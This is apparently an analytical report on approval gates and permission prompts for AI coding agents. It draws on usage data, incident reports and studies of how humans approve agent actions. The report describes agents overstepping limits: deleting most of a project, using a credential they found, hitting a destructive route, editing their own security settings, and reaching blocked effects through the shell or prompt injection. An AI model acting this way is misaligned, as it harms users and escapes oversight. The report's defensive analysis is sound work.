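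Other usage data are just as ambiguous. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The drop in interventions could mean that Claude needed less help or that people were paying less attention. On Anthropic's public API, which other developers use to build agents, people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

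*AI Agent Autonomy*, by Jellyfish Research, used Claude Code telemetry and found low human involvement in 9% of ordinary-length turns and 83% of the longest 0.1% of turns. Involvement counted as low if a person was active for no more than 30% of the turn. This measure would probably count someone who watched closely without typing as having low involvement, and Jellyfish Research couldn't tell an interruption from a user adding context.

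Even a user who follows an agent's work closely may not push back on its choices. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts used Claude Code for a realistic statistical analysis. The researchers randomly assigned the agent an option to favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. Experts can reasonably differ on these choices, so the result doesn't show that the analysts would have approved a destructive command.

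Counting interruptions per action instead of per turn would help separate the two interpretations, especially if auto-approved sessions were counted separately. It would also help to know when each interruption came. A manual prompt holds the action until someone answers, but someone who is only monitoring has to notice the action and stop it while it runs. They can stop a long, misguided refactoring halfway through, but an upload of private data may finish before they have read the command. If most interruptions of harmful actions came after the damage, monitoring would not have replaced approval for those actions.

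The most direct test would put known dangerous actions into both kinds of session, in a setting where they can't do real harm, and compare how many the users stop in time. An organisation could also look for evidence that someone reviews the agents' work. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed measures of how well AI companies oversee their agents. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, these cover how much activity a company monitors, how long review takes and how often it flags an agent's behaviour.

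Anthropic's figures for its own research and engineering illustrate such a record. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, about 30,000 agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform in August, and a monitoring system checked every action before it ran. The system blocked about one decision in 47,000, and a separate review of transcripts sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to people. Oversight here has moved largely to automated systems, although the figures don't show how many harmful actions those systems missed. A developer who turns off prompts on a laptop may have no comparable record.

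The data published so far fit both interpretations. When an action is fast and irreversible, it is safer to assume that auto-approval removes the check, because even a careful observer may be too late to stop it.

### When a loose setting makes sense

Some people have good reason to loosen their gates. If an agent works on a copy of the code in a disposable container, with no passwords and no network access, a bad command might mean ten minutes of rebuilding. Asking the user to approve every script would waste more time than it saves.

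The trade can be written as a comparison. A broad rule pays for itself if

N × t > N × p × d × H

where N is the number of prompts the rule removes, t the time each one takes, p the share of those commands that are dangerous, d the chance that the user would have refused a dangerous one, and H the cost of the harm in the same units as t.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rule removes 400 prompts a month at 10 seconds each, which saves about 67 minutes. Suppose also that one command in 10,000 is dangerous and that the user would have caught half of those. The prompts would then have prevented 0.02 accidents a month, so the rule is worthwhile if an accident loses less than about 56 hours of work. An accident in the disposable container would clearly lose less than that. On a machine with access to a production database, the loss might be far greater, and much of it may fall on colleagues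 or customers, who gained nothing from the missing prompts.

Under the formula, the less carefully a user reads prompts, the less protection they lose by removing them. If the user would catch only one dangerous command in ten, the break-even loss rises to about 278 hours. But this figure compares the broad rule only with careless approval. A sandbox or a narrower rule might save most of the same time at much lower risk.

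It is less clear whether people confine loose settings to safe places. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) described turning off permission checks as generally limited to isolated environments. Anthropic's June figures can't confirm or refute this, because they don't show where the 25% of sessions that began in bypass mode were running. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) and found that autonomy varied far more by developer than by activity, and that developers who granted more of it didn't report more safeguards. If people were carefully matching their settings to the risk, one would expect a different pattern, although activities such as testing or planning are only a rough guide to what an agent can reach.

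An agent's work is also less recoverable than it seems. Git can restore a file the developer has committed, but it can't take back a leaked password or an email to a customer. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of tool calls on its public API were irreversible. If a coding agent's work resembled that traffic, a run of 500 calls would still include about four irreversible ones. The user would presumably want most of those, but couldn't undo any they didn't want.

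A setting can also outlast the conditions that justified it. A rule allowing `python *` may be harmless in an experimental repository, but it stays in place when somebody adds credentials for a live service six months later. Bypass mode avoids this problem if the user sets it only inside a disposable container, because the permission disappears with the container.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a compromise for agents that run scientific workflows. By default, its agents can edit files in the user's workflow and data directories without asking, but they need approval to write anywhere else in the home directory, partly because an agent could otherwise change its own permission settings. They also need approval to submit a workflow, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine shell commands. These defaults remove many of the prompts that lead people to write broad rules, while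 keeping those for actions with wider effects. Users can still switch to a setting called autopilot, in which the agent never asks for approval.

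## Which actions never reach the gate

Strict settings protect a user only from actions that reach the gate. In the formula for P(stopped), r is the share of actions that do. Computer security has had a standard for this kind of check since 1972, and it is useful for finding the gaps in an agent's gate.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described how to make this safe even if a malicious user has a valid account and can write programs. The central idea is a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program is allowed to do. The list can be a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted operations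 in the cells.

Anderson set three requirements for the hardware and software that do the checking:

- The system always invokes the check.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

If a system suspends the check for certain programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism, so they must also resist tampering and be small enough to verify. Anderson's example of a failure was the HIS 635, a commercial computer. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but programs relied on the operating system for tasks such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended. The operating system and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to verify completely.

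A coding agent is rarely malicious in the way Anderson had in mind, and an approval gate can be useful without meeting a military standard. But an agent can bypass a check by accident when the easiest way to do its task avoids it.

### What the harness can see

A coding agent can usually change a file with either a built-in editing tool or a shell command. The harness implements the built-in tools itself, so it can check each call and the file's path. It checks only the text of a shell command, and its permission rules don't apply to the files the command opens or the other programs it starts while running.

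Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent that builds a project with a malicious dependency, a package of outside code the project needs. The package's build script reads the user's private SSH key and changes their shell settings. The approval prompt shows an ordinary build command, so even a careful reader will approve it. Afterwards, neither the user nor the agent knows what the script did.

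In this example every tool call went through the gate, but the theft of the key did not. The value of r therefore depends on whether one counts tool calls or the file accesses and network connections that follow from them. A harness can check 100% of the tool calls but only a small share of the accesses and connections. It is better to count the accesses and connections, because they cause the harm.

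Anderson's point about exempt programs applies when a user lets the agent run the project's build tool without approval. Security then depends on the build tool, its scripts and every package it downloads. Nobody has verified all of that code, and the agent can edit some of it.

### Why the text of a command doesn't settle its effect

Most harnesses filter shell commands by comparing their text with a list of patterns. But the effect of a command also depends on the machine:

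effect = f(text of the command, state of the machine)

The state includes the files, the installed programs and their settings. A filter that reads only the text is missing half of the input.

This is a problem for deny rules because many different commands can have the same effect. No list can guarantee that deletions are blocked, because it would have to contain every command that can delete something, including any program the agent might write itself.

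An allow rule matches the text of a command, but the same command can have different effects at different times. For example, `npm test` may do something else after the agent has edited the script it runs. An allow rule is safe only if the command is harmless in every state the machine might be in.

Deny rules on text still have some value, because an agent that has misunderstood a task will probably write the dangerous command in its usual form, which the rule will catch. They are much weaker when the agent is looking for a way around an earlier refusal or when an attacker chose the wording. In the formula, n may be high for honest mistakes and low for prompt injection, so a single average would hide the difference.

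A reference monitor avoids this problem because it checks each attempt to open a file as it happens, whichever program makes it, instead of interpreting commands. The operating system can do this, but a harness that only reads command text can't.

### Whether the agent can change its own gate

A coding agent's job is to edit files, and its permission settings are also stored in files. As described above, Claude Code, Codex and PegasusAI Studio, the system for scientific workflows, all restrict changes to those settings files. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) also identifies the shell profile, a script that the shell runs when it starts, as a file that could alter the agent's permissions.

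When an agent edits a shell profile, the shell runs what the agent wrote the next time the user opens a terminal. That may be days after the session ended, with no gate in place, so an approval gate can stop those commands only when the agent writes the file.

Some products protect these files poorly. Zhong and colleagues cite three reports in which agents that could write anywhere in a project changed the editor's security settings. Protecting the settings file only in the editing tool isn't enough, because programs started from the shell aren't subject to that tool's rules. It is safer to have the operating system make the file read-only for everything the agent runs.

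Sometimes the user removes the protection. In one of the reports, a Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The agent hadn't tampered with anything. The protection was a fixed rule that blocked a legitimate task, and the user could get around it only by turning it off.

### How much code someone would have to verify

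According to Zhong and colleagues, the default shell filter has about 800 lines of code in OpenCode, 1,500 in Gemini CLI, 4,700 in Codex and 5,600 in VS Code Copilot, so a careful engineer could read any of them. Outsiders can't read Claude Code's filter because its code is closed.

But reading the filter would show only which command texts it accepts. To know that the gate works, the engineer would also have to know what every accepted command can do on that machine, including what the programs it starts can do. An automated reviewer is even harder to verify because it is a language model. People can test it on examples but can't check its reasoning line by line.

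Testing alone wouldn't have satisfied Anderson. The Air Force study discussed "tiger teams", groups that try to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Every known team had succeeded so far, but Anderson argued that if one failed, the only safe conclusion would be that the system's security was unknown.

### Three places to put "ask first"

Suppose a user wants the agent to ask before it changes anything in a folder called `records`. The user could put this rule in three different places:

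| Where the rule is | What applies it | If the model tries to change the folder without asking |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt or a rules file | The model | The change goes ahead unless something else stops it |
| The harness | The program that runs tool calls | The harness holds any call that matches the rule, but a program started from the shell may still change the folder |
| The operating system | Checks on file access | The change fails, whichever program attempts it |

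A model can ignore a rule in its prompt, and the rule can also be lost during a long session. When the session gets too long for the model's context, the harness compacts it by replacing older text with a shorter version, which may leave out the rule. If that happens, a model that follows instructions more reliably wouldn't help, because the rule is no longer in its context.

Even when the model asks first, the user's answer doesn't apply to a specific action. The user might agree to "tidy up the records folder", and the next command might delete half the folder. A harness prompt shows the actual call, and the harness runs that call only if the user approves.

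A rule in the operating system covers the most, but it usually can't ask. Zhong and colleagues point out that common isolation mechanisms can't pause an access while the user decides. They only allow or refuse it, according to a policy that is already in place. (YoloFS, their own filesystem, adds the missing pause.)

The operating system also needs a way to tell the agent from the user. An agent normally runs with the user's own privileges, so the two share a row in Anderson's table. PegasusAI Studio does this deliberately. Thareja and colleagues explain that its scheduler treats a job submitted by an agent as a job submitted by that user. This keeps the agent from exceeding the user's rights and makes someone accountable for the job, but it can't stop the agent from deleting something the user is allowed to delete. A sandbox gives the agent its own row with fewer permissions.

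Instructions are still worth writing, because they can reduce the number of harmful actions that the agent attempts:

harmful actions that get through = A × (1 − P(stopped))

As an invented example, if an agent attempts ten harmful actions a year and the gate stops 70% of them, three get through. Adding an instruction that halves the attempts cuts this to 1.5. Without the gate, the same instruction would leave five. If the model loses the instruction partway through a session, the attempts go back up, but the gate still stops 70% of them.

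### How many written rules have an enforceable equivalent

Developers often write security rules in Claude Code's `CLAUDE.md` file. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) measured how many of these rules Claude Code could enforce with its built-in controls. The sample was 481 public files from GitHub. A program picked out 4,661 lines or sentences containing words such as "must" or "never", and a language model classified 870 of them as security rules. Two security practitioners independently checked 180 of the 4,661 without seeing the model's answers.

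Only about 4–16% of the security rules had a matching control, depending on how exact the match had to be. Under the strictest standard, the estimate was 4.4% (95% confidence interval 2.6–6.7%).

A deny rule can enforce "Never run `npm publish`" by blocking that command. No built-in permission rule can enforce "Never put customer secrets in logs", because the harness would have to recognise which text is a secret and which output is a log. Both are ordinary sentences in the same file, and the developer gets no indication that only the first can become a deny rule. Yan calls the file a "write-only channel" for this reason.

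A user who accepts more restrictions could enforce more of the rules than the figure suggests, because Yan didn't count a control as a match if it would also block many safe actions. The study left out hooks, which let a team write its own checks. In auto mode, the classifier reads `CLAUDE.md` too, so it may block an action that breaks a rule with no matching control, although that depends on a second model's judgement.

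The sample was also limited because GitHub's search returned at most 1,000 results, ranked by relevance. The method found only about two thirds of the security rules in the files Yan checked by hand. The study measured whether a control existed, not whether the developer had turned it on, so some of the rules that could be deny rules were presumably still only written instructions.

### A rules file tested beside a gate

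In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, independent researcher Dhuri (2026) tried to measure how a rules file affects an agent's behavior when the agent has a chance to break a rule. Dhuri deposited the hypotheses and analysis code in an online archive before running the experiment in October 2026. All the agents ran unattended with their vendors' permission prompts turned off, so the results don't show how well those prompts work.

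The boundary tests used Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. Each agent worked on small programming tasks that offered one of four temptations:

- A service refuses a request, and the documentation mentions an old route, marked "do not use", that would finish the job.
- The agent's own credential doesn't work, but a more powerful one is lying in a file, and a destructive administrative route is available.
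- Text that the agent reads while working tells it to send its access token to another address.
- A file recommends an unknown outside package that the task doesn't need.

Each temptation had five repositories. Every agent worked on each repository with no rules file, with a rules file that included a rule about that boundary, and with a neutral file with no relevant rule. That makes 15 runs for each combination of temptation and file condition.

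For the first three temptations, Dhuri built a gate between the agent and a simulated service. The gate contained no model. It compared each request with a short, fixed list of forbidden requests, blocked any match and logged the attempt in records the agent couldn't alter. This design comes much closer to meeting Anderson's requirements than a typical harness does, but it was possible only because Dhuri knew in advance exactly which requests to forbid.

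The agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 gated steps, 3 without a rules file and 2 with one. All five attempts came from OpenCode, and the gate blocked all 11 requests involved. In one step, OpenCode had a rules file but still sent seven requests to the destructive route, then cited the file's requirement for a second person's confirmation in its final message.

An error in the run script prevented the main comparison. Dhuri had planned to test agents with no file and agents with the rules file, each with and without the gate, but the script applied the gate to all of those runs. Only the runs with the neutral file had no gate. The experiment therefore can't show how often the agents would have succeeded with and without the rules.

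The sample was also too small. Dhuri's plan required at least 20 runs per condition for a verdict, but only 15 ran, so there was no verdict on any of the four boundary hypotheses. The counts also seem noisy. With the neutral file, a forbidden request reached the service in 7 of 45 cases, though the service refused three of them. With no file, the count was 3, even though the agent had no relevant rule in either condition. That gap is larger than the one between no file and the rules file, which was 3 against 2.

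There is no sign that the written rule made agents more likely to ask before acting. With the destructive route available, they asked for a person's confirmation in 11 of 15 runs without a file and in 8 of 15 with the rules file. The difference could easily be chance, and Dhuri alone judged the messages.

One result does suggest that the rules file had an effect. OpenCode used the credential it had found in all five runs without a file and in four of five with the neutral file. With the rules file, which prohibited this, the agent tried to use a credential only once, and the gate blocked the attempt before the credential reached the service.

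The package test had no gate, because adding a package changes a file in the repository and sends nothing to the simulated service. One agent, Codex CLI, added the planted package in a run with the neutral file, and a stricter list of forbidden requests wouldn't have prevented it.

Dhuri concludes that a rules file is advice and a gate is a control. That correctly describes how the two work, but the boundary tests didn't establish it. Better evidence comes from a separate set of ordinary programming tasks, where the effect of the same file varied greatly with the model. Codex CLI's score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7% because it applied one of the rules too strictly for the tests, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

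Other studies that Dhuri cites show that instructions can strongly influence agents. In one, Claude Code and Codex CLI followed an out-of-date instruction file in about 90% of their choices. In another, compliance was 67.0% when rules were only in the prompt and 88.3% when a system called ContextCov turned them into checks outside the model. 67% compliance may be good enough for a coding style, but probably not for a rule about deleting production data.

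### What 290 public reports show

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. They found 205 in GitHub issues, 31 on social media, 25 in product forums, 18 in blog posts and 11 in the US National Vulnerability Database. The reports cover 13 products, most often Claude Code (97) and Codex (61). They exclude duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action.

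The researchers classified 158 of the 290 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. To identify causes, they analysed 100 reports by hand and defined a set of labels. An AI agent then labelled all the reports, and the researchers reviewed its work and refined the definitions.

Six of the causes bear directly on the gate. The last column places each one in the chain from attempt to refusal:

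| Cause | Reports | Where the protection failed |
|---|---|---|
| The model ignored an instruction | 38 | The instruction didn't prevent the attempt |
| The instruction was no longer in the model's context | 28 | The instruction didn't prevent the attempt |
| A shell command fell outside the policy on built-in tools | 77 | The action didn't reach that policy (r) |
| A filter matched the text of a command, not its effect | 52 | No rule denied the action (n), or the gate didn't ask (q) |
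| The user had turned on automatic approval | 80 | The gate didn't ask (q) |
| The approval prompt was uninformative | 31 | The reviewer had little basis for refusing (d) |

If the agent first tried a built-in tool, was denied, and then used the shell, the failure also belongs under h, because the denial didn't stop the action.

The counts overlap. The first two rows add up to 66, but only 56 reports involved an instruction that the model didn't follow, so ten had both causes. The researchers found that the model contributed to 168 reports, the harness to 218 and the user to 105, a total of 491 for only 290 reports. A user may have automatic approval turned on when the model ignores an instruction. Either a model that followed the instruction or a working approval prompt might have saved the files, but removing one cause wouldn't necessarily have prevented the harm.

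Public reports also can't show how often any of this happens, because nobody knows how many sessions or commands the 290 reports came from, and people rarely file a report when a gate works. Claude Code may have 97 reports simply because many of its users post on GitHub.

Harm that nobody notices is probably also missing from the reports. Where the reports made it clear when, if ever, the user found out, 83% of users noticed immediately and 8% remained unaware. The cases in that 8% came from security researchers. A user who never notices a stolen password can't report it, so the true share of silent leaks could be much higher.

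The reports don't show how much risk automatic approval adds. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports, or about 28%, and Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions in June 2026 started in bypass mode. The similar percentages don't show that turning off prompts adds little risk, because the reports cover 13 products over two years and Anthropic's figure covers one product in one later month. Sessions without prompts may also be longer, or more often take place in disposable containers where an accident isn't worth reporting. Comparing the risks would require knowing how many harmful actions agents attempted in each kind of session and how many got through.

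## What a person does with an approval prompt

When a person answers the approval prompt, the outcome depends on d, the chance that the reviewer refuses a harmful action. Vendors know how often users approve prompts, but d can't be determined from that rate or from the denial rate of OpenAI's automated reviewer.

### Why a 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August announcement. Anthropic accepts that most of these commands are probably safe and routine, but takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. That may be true, but if most of the commands are safe, users who check each one carefully could have the same approval rate.

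In an invented example, an agent asks for approval 10,000 times, and 10 of the commands are dangerous. One user reads every prompt and refuses all 10 dangerous commands, along with 290 harmless ones she considers pointless or badly timed. Another user reads none of the prompts but refuses 300 at arbitrary moments because he wants to stop the agent and type something.

| | Attentive user | Inattentive user |
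|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands refused | 10 of 10 | 0.3 of 10, on average |
| Harmless commands refused | 290 of 9,990 | About 300 of 9,990 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

In general,

approval rate = 1 − [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

where p is the share of prompts that involve a dangerous command and f is the chance that the user refuses a harmless one. In the example, p is 1 in 1,000, so moving d all the way from 0 to 1 lowers the approval rate by only 0.1 percentage points. The rate mostly measures how often users refuse harmless commands.

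A change in the approval rate is just as ambiguous. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93% for Claude Code. If users now approve a larger share of commands, they may be paying less attention, or the agent may be proposing better ones.

A program that always predicted "approve" would match 97% of the answers Claude Code users give, but it would offer no protection. Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so a product that learns from earlier approvals shouldn't treat it as evidence of what the user will want next time.

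Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. So users don't approve everything they are shown. A plan is written in ordinary language and appears at a natural pause, and the user usually has an opinion about how to do the task. But the gap doesn't measure how closely users pay attention, because a plan is a draft and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for changes. A much larger share of plans than of commands probably should be rejected. Many of the people who review plans also chose plan mode because they wanted to check the approach first.

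### A study with planted commands

Anthropic tried to measure d with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not in their own code. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous.

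The testers refused the command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
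| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If d were 13.6% in real use, a gate in Manual mode would stop only about one harmful action in seven, even if every harmful action reached the gate, the gate always showed a prompt and every refusal prevented the action.

Neither reviewer stopped the command in 110 cases, about one in ten. Adding a person behind auto mode would have stopped only six more commands, raising the total from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%), and people would have had to answer every prompt that auto mode allowed to find those six. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2% of the ones it let through, so people and auto mode tended to miss the same commands, perhaps because those looked less alarming.

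The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Claude Code users refuse 3% of prompts in general, which is barely lower than that 5%. If the testers refused harmless prompts at about the same 3% rate, the danger of a command barely affected their decisions late in a session.

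Each tester saw only one dangerous command, though, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to make the swap. If it came after a set time, testers who approved quickly would have seen more prompts by then, and the late group would include more of those who never read them. Part of the fall from 17% to 5% would then reflect who was in each group rather than the effect of seeing 50 prompts.

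### How far the result applies to real work

With 1,053 testers, the sampling error on the 13.6% figure is about two percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is whether the testers behaved as developers would at work.

The study's setup probably made people less careful than usual. They had nothing of their own at risk, and paid participants may want to finish. They may also have assumed that nobody would let them destroy anything in a test environment. A developer who could lose a week of work, or a customer's data, has a better reason to read the prompt.

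Other features should have made the command easier to catch. People are often more careful when they know they are being evaluated. The planted command also replaced a prompt's text and wasn't part of the agent's work, so it may have looked out of place. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 63.6% of respondents said they check unexpected requests more carefully. A real overeager action would probably stand out less.

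It isn't clear how much the testers knew about shell commands. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in its text but "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, which Simon Willison described on his weblog in August 2026. Someone who tests apps for a living might not recognise a destructive command that most developers would.

Anthropic also doesn't say how many different commands it planted. If there were only a few dozen, auto mode's 89% would depend heavily on which ones they were, since the classifier would probably give the same answer each time it saw the same command. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. We would also need the figures for harmless commands to tell which reviewer is better overall.

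Anthropic had an interest in the study's outcome because it built the classifier that did well, and it published the study in the announcement that made auto mode the default. An outside vendor recorded the answers, but the commands still may not have been a fair sample of what agents do wrong.

Even so, these problems are unlikely to explain the whole gap. If real developers were three times as good as the testers, they would still catch only about 41% of the dangerous commands, less than half of auto mode's rate. Willison wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, but he readily believed that constant approval fails. He also pointed out that auto mode still missed 11%. The study is good evidence that people miss most dangerous commands when they answer many routine prompts about work they don't own, but the 13.6% figure isn't a reliable estimate for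 a developer guarding their own production database.

### What developers say about their own approvals

Surveys can reach people who use agents in their own projects, but the answers depend on what those people remember and admit. Wu and colleagues asked the 203 developers in their survey how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. In total, 64% answered "often" or "very often" for at least one type. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools.

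Developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully were not clearly more careful about its actions. Among the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review. Among the others it was 67%, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

A plausible reason for this is that developers can review code line by line whenever it suits them after the agent writes it. An approval prompt interrupts them, and they have to predict the effects of an action that hasn't happened yet. Some of those effects, such as a leaked password, never appear in the code, so even a careful code review can't make up for approving an action carelessly.

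Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Among those aware of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both how many incidents they heard about and how many actions they approved. Developers of safety-critical systems, which can injure people if they fail, also reported more approval without close review for six of the seven types of action.

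One habit did go with closer attention. Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly which lines changed in each file, less often waved through four types of action:

- reading secrets or other sensitive files
- accessing personal, customer, proprietary or regulated data
- changing deployment, infrastructure, database or production settings
- running destructive or privileged commands

Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve, but careful people may also prefer diffs. The researchers tested 76 pairs of review habits and action types, and only six associations remained after they corrected for the number of tests. One of the six was in the opposite direction, with developers who consulted documentation more likely to approve reading sensitive files without close review.

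These associations don't establish causation. A developer might have learned about an incident because a careless approval had caused it, or people who follow security news might be more willing to admit their habits. Approving a command without close review can also be reasonable, since a developer may recognise a harmless command at a glance. Wu and colleagues also didn't ask about allow rules, and someone whose rules let harmless commands through sees different prompts from someone who has no rules.

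The survey by Salerno and colleagues shows how much the wording of a question matters. They interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. When asked how they handle requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim and 20.6% said they approve by default (people could choose more than one answer). Elsewhere in the survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, so at least some of them did not say they read requests carefully.

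About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher, because people may not notice their own attention slipping.

### Habituation

Habituation is the tendency to respond less and less to something that keeps happening without consequence. Salerno and colleagues interviewed one practitioner who worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar ones: "So after that, I stopped caring". Another complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

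The problem is much older than AI agents. Earlier research found that many Android users paid little attention to permission requests and didn't understand them well. Web browsers had a similar problem with the warnings they show when they can't verify a site's identity. According to Wang and colleagues, so many users ignored the early versions that some people proposed abolishing them. Researchers instead simplified the language, showed the warnings less often and made the safe choice automatic, and more people heeded them.

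The problem is harder for coding agents because an agent in Manual mode may ask for approval dozens of times in an afternoon, while a browser can show no warning on nearly every page. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that a permission policy covered, and they found no way to turn this off or approve anything in advance.

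### Why people miss rare dangers

People are also more likely to miss something when it is rare. Psychologists have studied this by having people search images for a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase or a tumour in a scan. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage check in which the screeners' miss rate was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews many such experiments and reports miss rates that rise from 10% to 30–40% or more when targets become rarer and nothing else changes. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

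The main cause is a shift in how much evidence people want before they say that a target is there. Their ability to tell targets from other things changes much less. To see how this works, suppose that each command gives the user a feeling of suspicion, which we can score. Harmless commands average 0 and dangerous ones average 2, with a normal spread of 1 around each average. The user refuses any command whose score is above some threshold:

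| Threshold for refusing | Dangerous commands missed | Harmless commands refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 2.5 | 69% | 0.6% |

The user is equally good at telling dangerous commands from safe ones in all three rows. But when almost every alarm is false, they raise their threshold for refusing a command, which makes the work smoother and lets more dangerous commands through. That would be reasonable if a missed danger did about as much harm as a needless refusal, but with approval prompts it may do thousands of times as much.

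According to Caruso and colleagues, a leading theory adds another threshold, for how long people search before concluding that nothing is there. If so, a user would stop reading a long shell command sooner, perhaps before reaching the part that deletes something.

Feedback seems to make the shift worse. In several of the experiments Caruso and colleagues review, people became reluctant to report rare targets only when they learned after each attempt whether they had been right. A developer gets similar feedback all day, because they approve commands and see nothing bad happen. They also see nothing bad happen when a command they approved quietly leaks a password.

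These miss rates don't transfer to approval prompts, because reading a command differs from searching a picture. Even in picture searches, rarity doesn't always increase misses. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase when lesions were rare, even among novices, possibly because the task was relatively easy. If so, making dangerous commands easy to recognise would help.

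Habituation and rarity could both explain why Anthropic's testers did worse later in a session. By then they had seen more prompts, but none of the dangerous ones the study planted. Showing fewer prompts would reduce habituation, but to counter rarity, a larger share of the remaining prompts would also have to be dangerous.

Researchers have had limited success reducing the effect while targets stay rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a study that tried several methods, including slowing responses and pairing searchers. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also produced more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* looked at catch trials, which are known targets planted among ordinary cases, and found they did no better than having two people screen each case. A company could plant harmless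 test prompts in its developers' sessions to measure their attention, but the prompts might not improve it.

### When many of the prompts deserve a refusal

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives an idea of what people do when bad actions are common. The participants, who did not work in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The day's goals required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other 7 went beyond the goals, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Every prompt described the action in plain language.

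The 34 people who had to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones and let 94.1% of the required ones through. They spent about eight seconds on each prompt. The 59.6% is far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, but the studies differ in the people, the actions, the language of the prompts, the length of the session and the share of bad actions, so these two results can't show which difference mattered most.

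The participants still approved 40% of the actions nobody had asked for. Only 21% approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling, while 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Many probably judged whether an action seemed useful rather than whether they had authorised it.

Another group of 44 saw only the 10 actions that a model had referred to them, including all 7 unrequested ones. Although most of their prompts now should have been refused, they blocked 53.9%, slightly less than the people who saw every action. The difference may be due to chance, but the result doesn't support the idea that filtering out safe prompts is enough to make people stricter.

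A group of 35 people could write standing rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of these rules. When the assistant asked about an action they hadn't requested, they approved it 67% of the time. Choosing "ask" only postponed the decision, though it may have felt cautious. Yan warns that this group's approval rate isn't strictly comparable with the other groups' rates, because people's own rules determined which prompts they saw.

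Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even though people in a study missed 86% of dangerous commands. The advice makes sense if such reviews are rare and the reviewer expects them, knows the system, and understands how much harm a mistake could do, none of which was true of the study's testers.

### What a prompt has to show

Even an attentive person can't make a good decision without the relevant facts. As Zhong and colleagues found in their collection of public reports, many prompts show a command and leave the user to work out its effects. For the deletion of a branch on a team's server, used as an example in earlier sections, an informed decision would need something like this:

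| What the person needs to know | What the prompt could show (details invented) |
|---|---|
| What will change | The branch `old-login` on the team's server |
| Who else it affects | Two colleagues have worked on this branch |
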